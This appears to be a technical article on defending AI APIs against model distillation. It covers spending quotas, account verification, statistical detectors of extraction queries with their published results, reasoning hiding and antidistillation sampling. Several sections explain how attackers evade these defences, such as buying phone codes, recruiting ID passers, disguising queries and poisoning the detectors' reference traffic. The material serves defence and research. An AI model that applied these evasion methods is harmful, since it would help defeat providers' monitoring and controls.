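The simplest solution is to add each request's cost to the total once the answer is complete, as Cloudflare's gateway does. MLflow, an open-source program for managing AI applications, does much the same. Its *Budget Alerts & Limits* explains that the gateway lets the request that exceeds the budget finish and refuses only later ones. The operator's server can also report each request's points back to the edge. In an example from Cloudflare's *Request rate calculation*, a client with a limit of 400 points makes requests worth 100, 200 and 150. The edge accepts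 all three because the total is only 300 when the last one arrives, and then blocks the next.

Simultaneous requests can push the total much further over the limit. If a user with $1 left sends 200 requests at once, each costing $2, the gateway finds $1 in the balance every time it checks, because no answer is complete yet, and accepts $400 worth of work. Slow billing data causes the same problem. Stephen and Babar (2026) write in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that Google's project spending caps take about ten minutes to react and that customers pay for anything they use in the meantime. A customer who is also subject to the limit of $10 per ten minutes would overspend by roughly $10, so the short-term limit partly offsets the delay in the monthly cap.

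A gateway can avoid overspending by reserving the maximum and refunding the difference. Let p be the number of tokens in the prompt, m the maximum length of the answer, and w the weight of an output token. Before the model runs, the gateway deducts

p + wm

from the client's quota, or refuses the request if too little is left. It has to check and deduct in a single step, because otherwise two requests could claim the same tokens. The model then stops after at most m tokens. If the answer turns out to have a tokens, the gateway returns w(m − a) to the quota. It also needs a time limit on reservations, so that a server crash doesn't tie up a client's quota indefinitely.

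Suppose a client has 100,000 tokens of quota left and sends three requests, each with p = 4,000, m = 8,000 and w = 5. Each needs a reservation of 44,000, so the gateway accepts two and refuses the third, leaving 12,000. When one answer ends after 1,000 tokens, it has used only 9,000 of its 44,000. The gateway returns the other 35,000, which brings the balance to 47,000, and will now accept the third request if the client resends it.

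Although the client can't exceed the quota, setting a high maximum answer length wastes capacity. The full 100,000 would have covered 11 answers of this length, but the gateway could run only two at once. OpenAI also counts the maximum in advance and advises customers to set it close to the length they expect.

AWS reserves fewer tokens by leaving out the output weight. In its example, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count towards the quota, a maximum of 32,000 output tokens and an output weight of 5. AWS reserves 36,000 tokens, and after an answer of 1,000 tokens it deducts 9,000 and returns the rest. If the customer lowers the maximum to 1,250, AWS reserves only 5,250, but the same answer still uses 9,000. With a quota of 100,000, a customer could start 19 such requests together and use 171,000. AWS updates the deduction while the model is still generating the answer, so the customer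 could not start many more.

Anthropic counts each output token as the model produces it instead of reserving quota in advance. Customers can set a high output maximum without losing capacity, but answers already in progress can take an account past its limit unless the server cuts them off. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, another of its services stops generating when the output quota runs out, leaving the customer with an unfinished answer.

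### Counters at many locations

An edge network has data centres around the world, and a client's requests may reach several of them. Desgats explains that Cloudflare counts requests separately in each data centre because consulting one central counter would slow requests down, and a fault in that counter could affect the whole network. Separate counting works well for limits on network addresses because the network normally sends all traffic from one address to the same data centre.

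Counting requests separately at each edge location works less well for limits on API keys. Someone with a stolen key can use it through proxies in many countries, so each location counts only part of the traffic. If each of 20 locations allows 100 requests a minute, the thief can make 2,000 a minute. Cloudflare and Vercel warn customers about this.

Some networks add up the request counts from all their locations, but the totals can be several seconds out of date. If the delay is d seconds, a client that sends s requests per second can get about s × d extra requests through. At the peak rate of the attack on Vercel, 1,300 requests a minute, a three-second delay would let through 65 extra requests. They would cost about 33 cents at half a cent each, or $130 at $2 each.

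Request counts can lag even within one data centre. Cloudflare's servers update the counter in the background so that honest visitors don't have to wait, so a short burst of requests can get through before the block takes effect. Cloudflare also lets requests through uncounted when its equipment is overloaded, and does not notify the customer.

These errors matter little if the edge only has to stop large floods. The gateway can keep the exact quota for each account in a single database. A lookup that takes a few milliseconds might noticeably slow a web page that loads a hundred files, but not an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

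### How limits slow down extraction

To collect B answers through n accounts, each allowed r queries a day, an attacker needs

B / (nr)

days. At 1,000 queries a day, a million answers take 1,000 days with one account but only ten days with a hundred. If each account costs c dollars, the accounts needed to finish in T days cost

cB / (rT)

in total. Halving the daily limit and doubling the price of an account have the same effect on the attacker. They affect honest customers differently, because someone who needs one account pays the higher price once but has to live with the lower limit every day. An operator would therefore usually do better to make accounts more expensive to obtain. A public chatbot without a login has no accounts, so n is the number of addresses or devices the attacker can use.

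On a developer API, r often depends on the spending cap. Anthropic accepts batches of up to 100,000 prompts for work that can wait, so the number of requests does little to limit collection. At half a cent per answer, a customer with a $500 cap can buy 100,000 answers a month. Ten such customers can collect a million for $5,000, unless they use stolen cards or promotional credit.

Usage limits offer almost no protection against a customer on the highest tier. At half a cent each, the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $80,000. One account with a $200,000 cap could buy them in a month. Providers therefore need to know more about their largest customers than whether they pay.

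### Phone numbers, payments and waiting periods

OpenAI requires customers to verify a phone number before creating their first API key. *What does phone verification look like?* lists landlines and internet phone numbers among the numbers OpenAI refuses. One number can verify at most three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

Attackers can pass phone checks by buying verification codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a year of data on sellers who receive these codes for other people. The average price was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules kept prices high in Japan. These averages cover more than 500 platforms, mostly outside AI. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts,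 one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. At $0.26 a try, an account would cost $1.24 on average from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the use of physical SIM cards, which platforms have trouble distinguishing from those of ordinary customers. Refusing internet-based numbers therefore raises the price somewhat, but if a provider accepts numbers from many countries, attackers can buy the cheapest ones.

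A required prepayment adds to an attacker's costs only if the provider closes the account before the credit is spent. Google's *Billing* sets the minimum prepayment at $10, all of which an attacker can spend on answers. Resellers who rely on free credit or stolen cards do not pay even that. Google has removed one source of free access by excluding the Gemini API from its $300 free trial since March 2026.

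New accounts are less useful to an attacker if their limits start low and grow slowly. Anthropic puts some new customers in an "Evaluation tier" with lower limits until they build up a history. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait, and its third requires $1,000 and a 30-day wait. Spending more does not shorten the wait, so a reseller whose accounts last only two weeks never reaches the highest limits.

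Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict sudden growth on existing accounts. Anthropic lets a customer's use in any minute exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from one million to ten million tokens a minute takes about an hour and a half. This delay gives a provider time to react to a prompt storm, but it barely slows someone prepared to collect answers for a month. A stolen key from a busy company avoids most of these restrictions because it comes with the company's history and high limits.

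### Verifying people and companies

Identity checks are meant to limit an attacker's accounts by the number of people they can recruit, rather than the number of phone codes they can buy. OpenAI introduced them for organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products require a business check, an identity check or both. A business may have to provide its legal name, address, and tax or registration number. A person has to photograph a physical government ID and, if asked, take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail can keep the access they already have, so the check protects only particular models and features.

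Anthropic has required ID and a live selfie from selected users since April 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Organisations also have to provide a registration number.

These checks support Anthropic's regional restrictions. ChinaTalk lists phone numbers, overseas credit cards and matching billing addresses as the basic barriers to customers in mainland China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions, and gave distillation as one of the reasons. An address or card number cannot show who owns a company, so Anthropic needs business records to enforce this rule. A reseller can still supply a banned company through accounts in other people's names.

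Tom's Hardware, citing research by Zilan Qian, reports that resellers have recruited people in lower-income countries to pass Anthropic's ID and selfie checks in person. The article doesn't give a price, but compares the practice to an earlier black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. If a recruit also cost $30, identity checks would raise the price of an account more than a hundredfold compared with a US phone code. The last two columns of the table use figures from the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges.

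| What the attacker buys for each account | Price | 100 accounts | 24,000 accounts | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British phone code | $0.10 | $10 | $2,400 | 0.02 cents |
| US phone code | $0.26 | $26 | $6,240 | 0.04 cents |
| Japanese phone code | $4.93 | $493 | $118,320 | 0.7 cents |
| Recruit who passes an ID check | $30 (assumed) | $3,000 | $720,000 | 4.5 cents |

A company that spends millions of dollars on training might accept even the highest of these totals, but an extra 4.5 cents per answer would put a reseller of cheap answers from a small model out of business.

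### Privacy, exclusion and accounts for sale

An identity check links a person's passport to an account that may contain medical questions, legal problems or unpublished work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or use them for training. Anthropic may have to disclose verification data if it receives a valid legal demand.

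Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* describes users' concerns about Persona, including an earlier exposure of ID images in another context. It also notes that people have so far been able to use chatbots under a pseudonym. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting the images after the check, but to enforce one account per person, someone has to keep enough information to recognise a returning user.

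The checks also exclude some honest customers. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, refuses digital ones and does not allow staff to override a failed result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who works alone describes being locked out after submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account in English, and then being refused a second attempt with a passport. The limit on phone numbers causes similar trouble. *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses* asks what people should do when they change jobs or consult for several organisations. These complaints do not show how common the problem is, but people without a company's legal department or a contact at OpenAI are the most likely to have it.

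Even a correct identity check shows only who opened an account, and that person can sell it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found shops selling TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check, and Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Claude accounts are sold on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. A provider can make this trade harder by asking for a new selfie when an account's behaviour suddenly changes, because the seller must then stay available to the buyer. But many honest API customers are companies whose software runs overnight, when nobody is available to take a selfie.

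## Detecting extraction from the prompts

An attacker with verified accounts still has to send prompts to the model, and the operator can read them. A single prompt rarely reveals an attack, so most research on detecting extraction examines many prompts together.

### Filters that judge one prompt at a time

An AI firewall such as Akamai's examines each prompt before the model runs, and can also check the model's answer for toxic content and confidential data. It can run at the edge, or an application can call it through an API. Such a filter works when a single message contains evidence of the attack. For example, filters that checked the question stopped document-scraping attacks that told a chatbot to copy text, but not the IKEA attack, which asked ordinary questions.

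Attackers can also extract a model with ordinary prompts, such as sentences from Wikipedia, public exam questions and requests for medical facts. A student and an attacker may ask for the solution to the same mathematics problem, and the wording does not show what either will do with the answer. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the signs of an attack as a large volume of prompts in a few areas, repetitive structure and content that suits training. A filter that checks each prompt separately can't detect volume or repetition.

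*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested two methods that rate how unusual an individual text is. Each method's score is how often it would rank a random extraction query as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. DATE scored 49.5%, and a method based on Mahalanobis distance scored 70.1%. The Mahalanobis method had scored at least 97.6% when its developers tested it on recognising requests outside a chatbot's intended subjects. Without published detection rates, there is little reason to expect Akamai's firewall to recognise an attack made up of ordinary questions.

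### PRADA and SEAT

*PRADA* (2018) introduced a detector that protects image classifiers by analyzing each client's queries as a series. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image the model put in the same category. In normal traffic, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes artificial images by altering earlier ones in fixed steps produces many distances of the same size. Once a client has sent about 100 images, PRADA tests how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor. On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, it caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, without false alarms. A third, slower attack sent 5,560 queries before PRADA detected it.

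PRADA depends on the attacker using artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it is insensitive to attacks that use natural images. SEAT, a later detector, counts the pairs of very similar queries that an account sends. Both did well on images, but in Liu and colleagues' tests on text, their original versions worked about as well as picking users at random. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of normal users, and SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of normal users.

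Both methods also judge each account separately, so an attacker can evade them by spreading queries across more accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that no extraction detector at the time combined queries from different users.

### How maximum mean discrepancy works

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector compares a traffic window, a batch of queries from one account or many, with the operator's normal traffic. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical measure of how much two collections of data differ.

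First, the detector computes an embedding of each query, as a chatbot does when it retrieves documents. A function called a kernel then converts the distance between two embeddings, x and y, into a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The number σ determines how close two queries must be to count as similar. The researchers derive a base value from the median distance between normal queries, then average the results for four values of σ between half and four times that base.

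For a window X of m queries and a batch Y of n normal queries, the detector computes

MMD²(X, Y) = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

The first term is the average similarity within the window, and the second is the average similarity within the normal batch. Both leave out the comparison of a query with itself. The last term is twice the average similarity between queries in the window and queries in the normal batch.

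Suppose pairs of normal queries have an average similarity of 0.5. If the window also contains normal queries, all three averages are about 0.5, and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the window contains only mathematics problems, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another but only 0.4 to normal queries. The result is then 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Two normal batches also differ slightly by chance, so the operator needs a threshold. The researchers compare 1,000 pairs of batches from past normal traffic and set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of the comparisons exceed. This takes no examples of attacks. The detector then compares each new window T with 20 normal batches, R₁ to R₂₀, and averages the results:

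s(T) = (1/20) Σ MMD²(Rᵢ, T)

It flags the window if s(T) > τ.

Averaging over 20 comparison batches removes much of the chance variation, so the false positive rate is lower than the 5% this threshold might suggest. The detector flagged 0.3% of normal windows when it used 20 batches and 5.3% when it used one.

Scoring a window takes about a third of a second. That is fast enough to analyse a gateway's logs, but too slow for an edge server that has milliseconds to judge each request.

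### Results on fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries from four families of extraction methods with normal queries from public collections, making fourteen pairs. Each window contained 1,500 queries. They also adapted older methods to text and to traffic windows.

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | SEAT, adapted | PRADA, adapted |
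|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but it flagged almost 50 times as many normal windows.

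MMD's detection rate falls steeply when attack queries make up less than 10% of the window, because the expected value of MMD² is proportional to the square of their share. It is a hundredth of its value for a pure attack at 10%, and a four-hundredth at 5%. Larger windows help because they reduce chance variation. In a further test on five of the pairs, with 5% attack queries, MMD flagged only 1.2% of windows that held 100 queries but 74.4% of those that held 1,500.

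The results also varied greatly between pairs. In windows with 5% attack queries, MMD detected every Model Leeching attack, which puts its questions into fixed templates. It detected only 4% of attacks that sent Wikipedia-based text to a service that normally answered questions about short passages.

The normal traffic made the task easier than it would be for a general-purpose assistant. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, it came from a single public data set, such as film reviews or news articles. Only one pair used real chatbot conversations, and those were all about medicine. Users ask a general-purpose assistant about almost anything, so attack queries would stand out less. The 0.3% false positive rate is also uncertain, because it represents about six alarms in 2,100 normal windows. The researchers drew those windows repeatedly from the same small pools of queries.

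### An attacker who adapts, and reference traffic that contains attacks

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested two such strategies against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one strategy and 78% with the other. When they made up 10% or more, detection remained at 100%. Disguising the queries also reduced the copies' accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the copies lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing. The test covered only one simple task, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

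A more serious weakness is that an operator can't be sure its past traffic was free of attacks. The researchers mixed attack queries into the reference traffic and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference traffic | Normal windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
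| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the reference consists of attack queries, a window with the same mixture looks normal and a clean window looks suspicious. An operator would notice this because most of its normal traffic would raise alarms. With 1% contamination, detection of the most diluted attacks falls by half, but the false positive rate stays the same, so the operator gets no such warning.

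Attackers can also contaminate the reference slowly. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested several detectors against a campaign that grew gradually during the calibration weeks. The best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises operators to keep an old, frozen copy of the reference beside the current one. The frozen copy cannot replace the current one because users' interests change. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks and never updated produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

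### Attack queries that come from real users

The October 2026 benchmark of six extraction methods also tested the detectors MMD, PRADA and SEAT. Liu and Dong, who designed MMD, also worked on the benchmark. The results depended on where the attacker's questions came from. SeqKD used the fixed pool, 80% of which was real users' requests, while QEDKS generated nearly all of its questions itself.

| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged | QEDKS windows flagged | Normal windows flagged |
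|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to how an attacker produces questions. They can't detect the copying itself, because the attacker trains the surrogate model elsewhere.

Each attack supplied 20 windows, but only four windows of normal traffic were available to measure false positives, so PRADA's 25% represents one false alarm. Each window contained just 50 queries, which may partly explain why MMD missed SeqKD. If normal traffic resembled the real requests in the pool, only the other 20%, mostly exam-style questions, would have looked unusual. The smallest share of unusual queries that MMD can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the window size. A 1,500-query window has a reasonable chance of detecting a 5% share, so a 50-query window would need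 about 27%. A larger window might therefore have caught SeqKD, but it would help little against an attacker who sent only real requests.

Khilar separately tested MMD on real ChatGPT conversations, adding queries from 50 attacking accounts to those of ordinary users. MMD flagged 60% of weeks when the attackers sent generated mathematics problems, 32% when they sent programming tasks, and 1% when they sent varied instructions or real users' prompts. It also flagged 11.6% of weeks without an attack, although Khilar had set the threshold to flag only 1%. The June study's false positive rate of 0.3% is probably lower than a live service would see, because its reference and normal test windows came from the same collections of queries, so the topics could not change over time.

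Natural questions can still be inefficient for an attacker, because few of them teach the surrogate the desired skill. Only about 1.5% of the real prompts in Khilar's data concerned mathematics. Khilar trained a very small model on the answers from each campaign and measured its gain on school mathematics problems. Campaigns that evaded every detector produced at most 42% of the gain of an undisguised one. This result comes from one small model and one test, with two training runs, so the loss from disguise could be quite different for a large surrogate.

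### How many alarms are true

As with filters on single requests, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of windows that contain an attack, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one window in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Among 100,000 windows, it correctly flags 100 attacks and wrongly flags about 300 other windows, so about a quarter of the alarms are true. If attack queries make up 5% of each attack window, MMD catches 59 of the 100 attacks, and about one alarm in six is true. With the false positive rate of 11.6% that Khilar measured, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true, even if the detector caught every attack.

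The number of alarms also matters, because people have to investigate them. The service analysed in *A Year in LLM Serving* handled 6.12 billion requests in a year, or about 11,200 windows a day at 1,500 queries per window. A false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 34 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. A rate of 11.6% would produce about 1,300. An alarm on a window that combines many accounts also does not identify the attacker, so if 10% of the queries are hostile, investigators still have to find those 150 among the 1,500.

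An operator could wait for a second alarm before acting. This would eliminate most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by an honest customer's unusual needs. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row for the same customer would be 0.3% × 0.3%, or about one in 110,000. They are probably not independent, because a company that uses a general-purpose assistant only to translate patents, for example, will look unusual in every window.

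### Answers the attacker already has

By the time a 1,500-query window is full, the model has normally answered almost all of the queries in it. An attacker who needs only 1,000 answers, the usual budget in the October benchmark, would finish before the first window filled. Smaller windows give earlier warnings but are much worse at detecting diluted attacks.

PRADA has the same problem, even though it needs far fewer queries to detect an attack. It detected one attack on the digit-reading model after 130 queries, but according to *PRADA*, the attacker's copy had already reached an agreement score of about 83% with the original. Continuing to 102,400 queries would have raised the score to 98%.

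Khilar measured how much an attacker gains before the first alarm. The detectors typically flagged a campaign of about 1,640 queries a week in its first week. By then, the small surrogate had improved by 8.8 percentage points on the mathematics test, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 answers. The weekly alarms also produced at least one false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without an attack. A stricter rule limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it took three weeks to flag the campaign, and the surrogate had by then gained 12.7 points. Another small model gained 9.8 points from its first 100 answers and nothing more from 900. Khilar attributes this to the model learning the expected answer format, since it already had the mathematical skill.

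Spreading queries across accounts delays detection further. An account that sends 22 requests a day takes 68 days to fill a window of 1,500. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the average account would never have filled a window. The operator can fill windows faster by combining all its customers' traffic, but that dilutes the attack. On a service that handles 6.12 billion requests a year, 16 million exchanges spread over the year would make up less than 0.3% of the traffic, far below the 5% at which MMD already performs poorly.

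Batch jobs are an exception to the timing problem. When a customer submits 100,000 prompts for processing overnight, the operator has all of them before the model answers any, and can test the whole batch first. The customer isn't expecting an immediate answer and would hardly notice the delay.

### Linking accounts by payment, timing and content

A traffic window is more useful if it contains only accounts that probably belong together. The most direct evidence of a link is technical, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic found in the DeepSeek campaign.

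Timing can reveal that accounts are linked, because one program may switch many accounts on and off together, while unrelated customers use a service independently. Suppose two accounts are each active during 72 of the 720 hours in a month. If their activity were random and unrelated, they would overlap for about 7 hours, so an overlap of 60 hours would be strong evidence of a link. But customers who work the same hours overlap more by chance. If both accounts are active only within the same 240 working hours, the expected overlap rises to about 22 hours, so the operator has to compare accounts with others active at similar hours.

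Repeated wording can also indicate extraction. Khilar summarises a campaign that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, in which more than 3,500 accounts made more than 151 million exchanges in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. Each account also sent several hundred requests a day, which a per-account limit might have caught.

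Attackers can vary their wording, so Khilar tested whether the subjects of their questions are enough to link accounts when payment and network evidence is missing. For each account, the monitor calculates how its subjects differ from those in the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same direction, by any amount. This makes it harder to hide an attack by adding ordinary prompts to every account, because they reduce the size of the difference but barely change its direction.

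Khilar tested the monitor on 17 weeks of conversations that were not used to design it. It detected a campaign of mathematics problems in every week. When ordinary prompts made up half of the attackers' traffic, it detected between 50% and 96% of campaigns, depending on the set-up, and the false alarm rate was about 2% or less. In earlier tests, detectors that judged each account separately had detected at most 1% of such campaigns.

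In these tests, the attackers controlled at least 10% of the accounts. When they controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught attacks reliably at an acceptable false alarm rate. A campaign with 24,000 accounts would fall below 2.5% on any service with more than 960,000 active accounts.

Prompt content is more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once the operator has linked some of them. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor identified 96–100% of the full set. Khilar assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size, so this result is a best case.

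Payment evidence can also help confirm an alarm. In the earlier example, with 100 true alarms and 300 false ones, suppose that half of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones involve accounts that share a payment card. An operator that acts only on those alarms catches 50 attacks and wrongly accuses three customers or groups. About 94% of its accusations are correct, but it misses the other 50 attacks.

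### Honest groups that look like attackers

Independent users often ask similar questions at the same time. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run scripts that share one template from several accounts. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group in the same week. When Khilar simulated an honest team running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the best detector flagged the team every time. Testing a model before buying access is normal, so an operator should have someone review the evidence before banning a group.

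*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* warns that a detector with a shared log of all users' queries can leak information about them. Someone could send a query and infer from the detector's reaction whether another customer had recently asked something similar.

Campaigns that relay real customers' questions may be impossible to detect from the prompts. In one case from Anthropic's September report, as Khilar describes it, 5,380 accounts passed on nearly 300,000 requests from customers over ten days, so each account averaged about six a day. If such accounts behave exactly like groups of honest users, any test that catches them will flag the honest groups equally often. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and real ones may leave traces, such as several people's conversations mixed together in one account.

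An operator can also test a suspicious group of accounts by slowing them down at random times and checking whether other accounts take over the work. In Khilar's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that moved its requests to other accounts, but it also flagged 82–98% of honest teams whose software automatically switched to a backup account. The test took twelve weeks, during which any honest customers in the group had slower service.

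## Making stolen answers less useful

An operator that suspects a customer of copying its model, but can't prove it, may keep answering and try to make the answers less useful as training data. Withholding token probabilities makes the model's last layer more expensive to recover, but if the API offers a bias setting, an attacker can still use it to work out the scores. Withholding them also doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate on text alone, as in Liu and colleagues' October benchmark. The other defences therefore hide or change the text. Some apply to every customer, while others target suspects and can harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

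### Hiding the model's reasoning

A surrogate can learn more from a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning than from its final answer, so providers have a strong reason to hide that reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that Claude's API returns reasoning separately from the answer, with an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer's software sends this copy back with the next message, so Claude can build on its earlier reasoning without the customer reading the full text.

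Anthropic tested how much worse a surrogate model performs when a copier trains it on summaries instead of full reasoning. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a surrogate trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning solved 71.8%. How much protection this provides depends on how good the surrogate was before training. If it started at 60%, the summaries still added 11.8 of the 20.4 points that full reasoning would have added. If it started at 70%, they added only 1.8 of 10.4 points.

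Summaries also make it harder for honest customers to check a model's work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can misstate the original reasoning or obscure a key step. Hidden reasoning is also not fully secure, since attackers have extracted it from commercial APIs.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers "by around 90 to 99 percent". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This measure leaves out final answers, which are also useful for training, and does not show how much worse the resulting copies are.

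Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens a day that Anthropic detected, plus 10 million that it missed. If the detected amount fell to 5 million and the undetected amount stayed the same, Anthropic would measure a 95% fall, but the true fall would be 86%.

Under one new defence, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if a developer sends back encrypted reasoning after changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before it. The rule applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic finds most distillation abuse among new accounts. Older accounts are therefore more valuable to resellers while those models remain on sale.

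Legitimate software also edits earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten a long history, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Its developers may have to rewrite it. Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten a conversation and change tools. Developers can also let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then answers without it and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

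Deleting sensitive information has become more awkward too. The developers' edition of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* instructs anyone who removes a secret or personal data from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning after it first appeared. If a password appears near the start of a long agent task, removing it later means losing nearly all of Claude's reasoning so far.

On several models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This stops distillers from moving collected conversations to a new account after a ban. It also benefits honest customers by limiting what a leaked conversation can reveal.

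Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, an agent task with 200 model calls would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. But errors probably cluster among customers whose normal work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards whose false positive rate is below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that honest customers can therefore pay for a request that produces no answer. Suppose 3,000 requests in a million are hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It blocks 2,700 hostile requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so more than a quarter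 of the blocked requests come from honest customers.

Anthropic charges for refused requests because free refusals let an attacker keep trying different approaches without paying. The average honest customer loses little, since at most one legitimate request in 1,000 is wrongly blocked. But Anthropic earns money from its own mistakes under this policy, and an attacker with a stolen card pays nothing. Refunding honest customers after a successful appeal would cost Anthropic little, and distillers would still have to pay.

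Anthropic also lowers the limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider that does nothing keeps this income. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection. A large fall in extraction from Claude could therefore coincide with an increase elsewhere.

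When Anthropic published its results, the rule on new accounts had been in force for six weeks and the charges for only 18 days, which gave distillers little time to respond. The 90–99% figure describes how well the defences worked against the methods then in use, and a new method could reverse much of the gain.

### How antidistillation sampling chooses words

A provider can also change the text that customers see. Antidistillation sampling changes how the model chooses tokens so that the text remains readable but trains a worse surrogate. The provider cannot see the attacker's surrogate, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, to predict which tokens will make the surrogate worse.

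Training a student on a token shifts its parameters to make that token more probable. The provider looks for tokens whose shift would also increase the student's errors on a test, such as a set of mathematics problems. A trial training step for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut. The provider makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that increases its errors. The harmful tokens are approximately those that this worse copy finds more probable than the original proxy does. For a shift of size ε, the harm score of token x is

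Δ(x) = (log P_worse(x) − log P_proxy(x)) / ε

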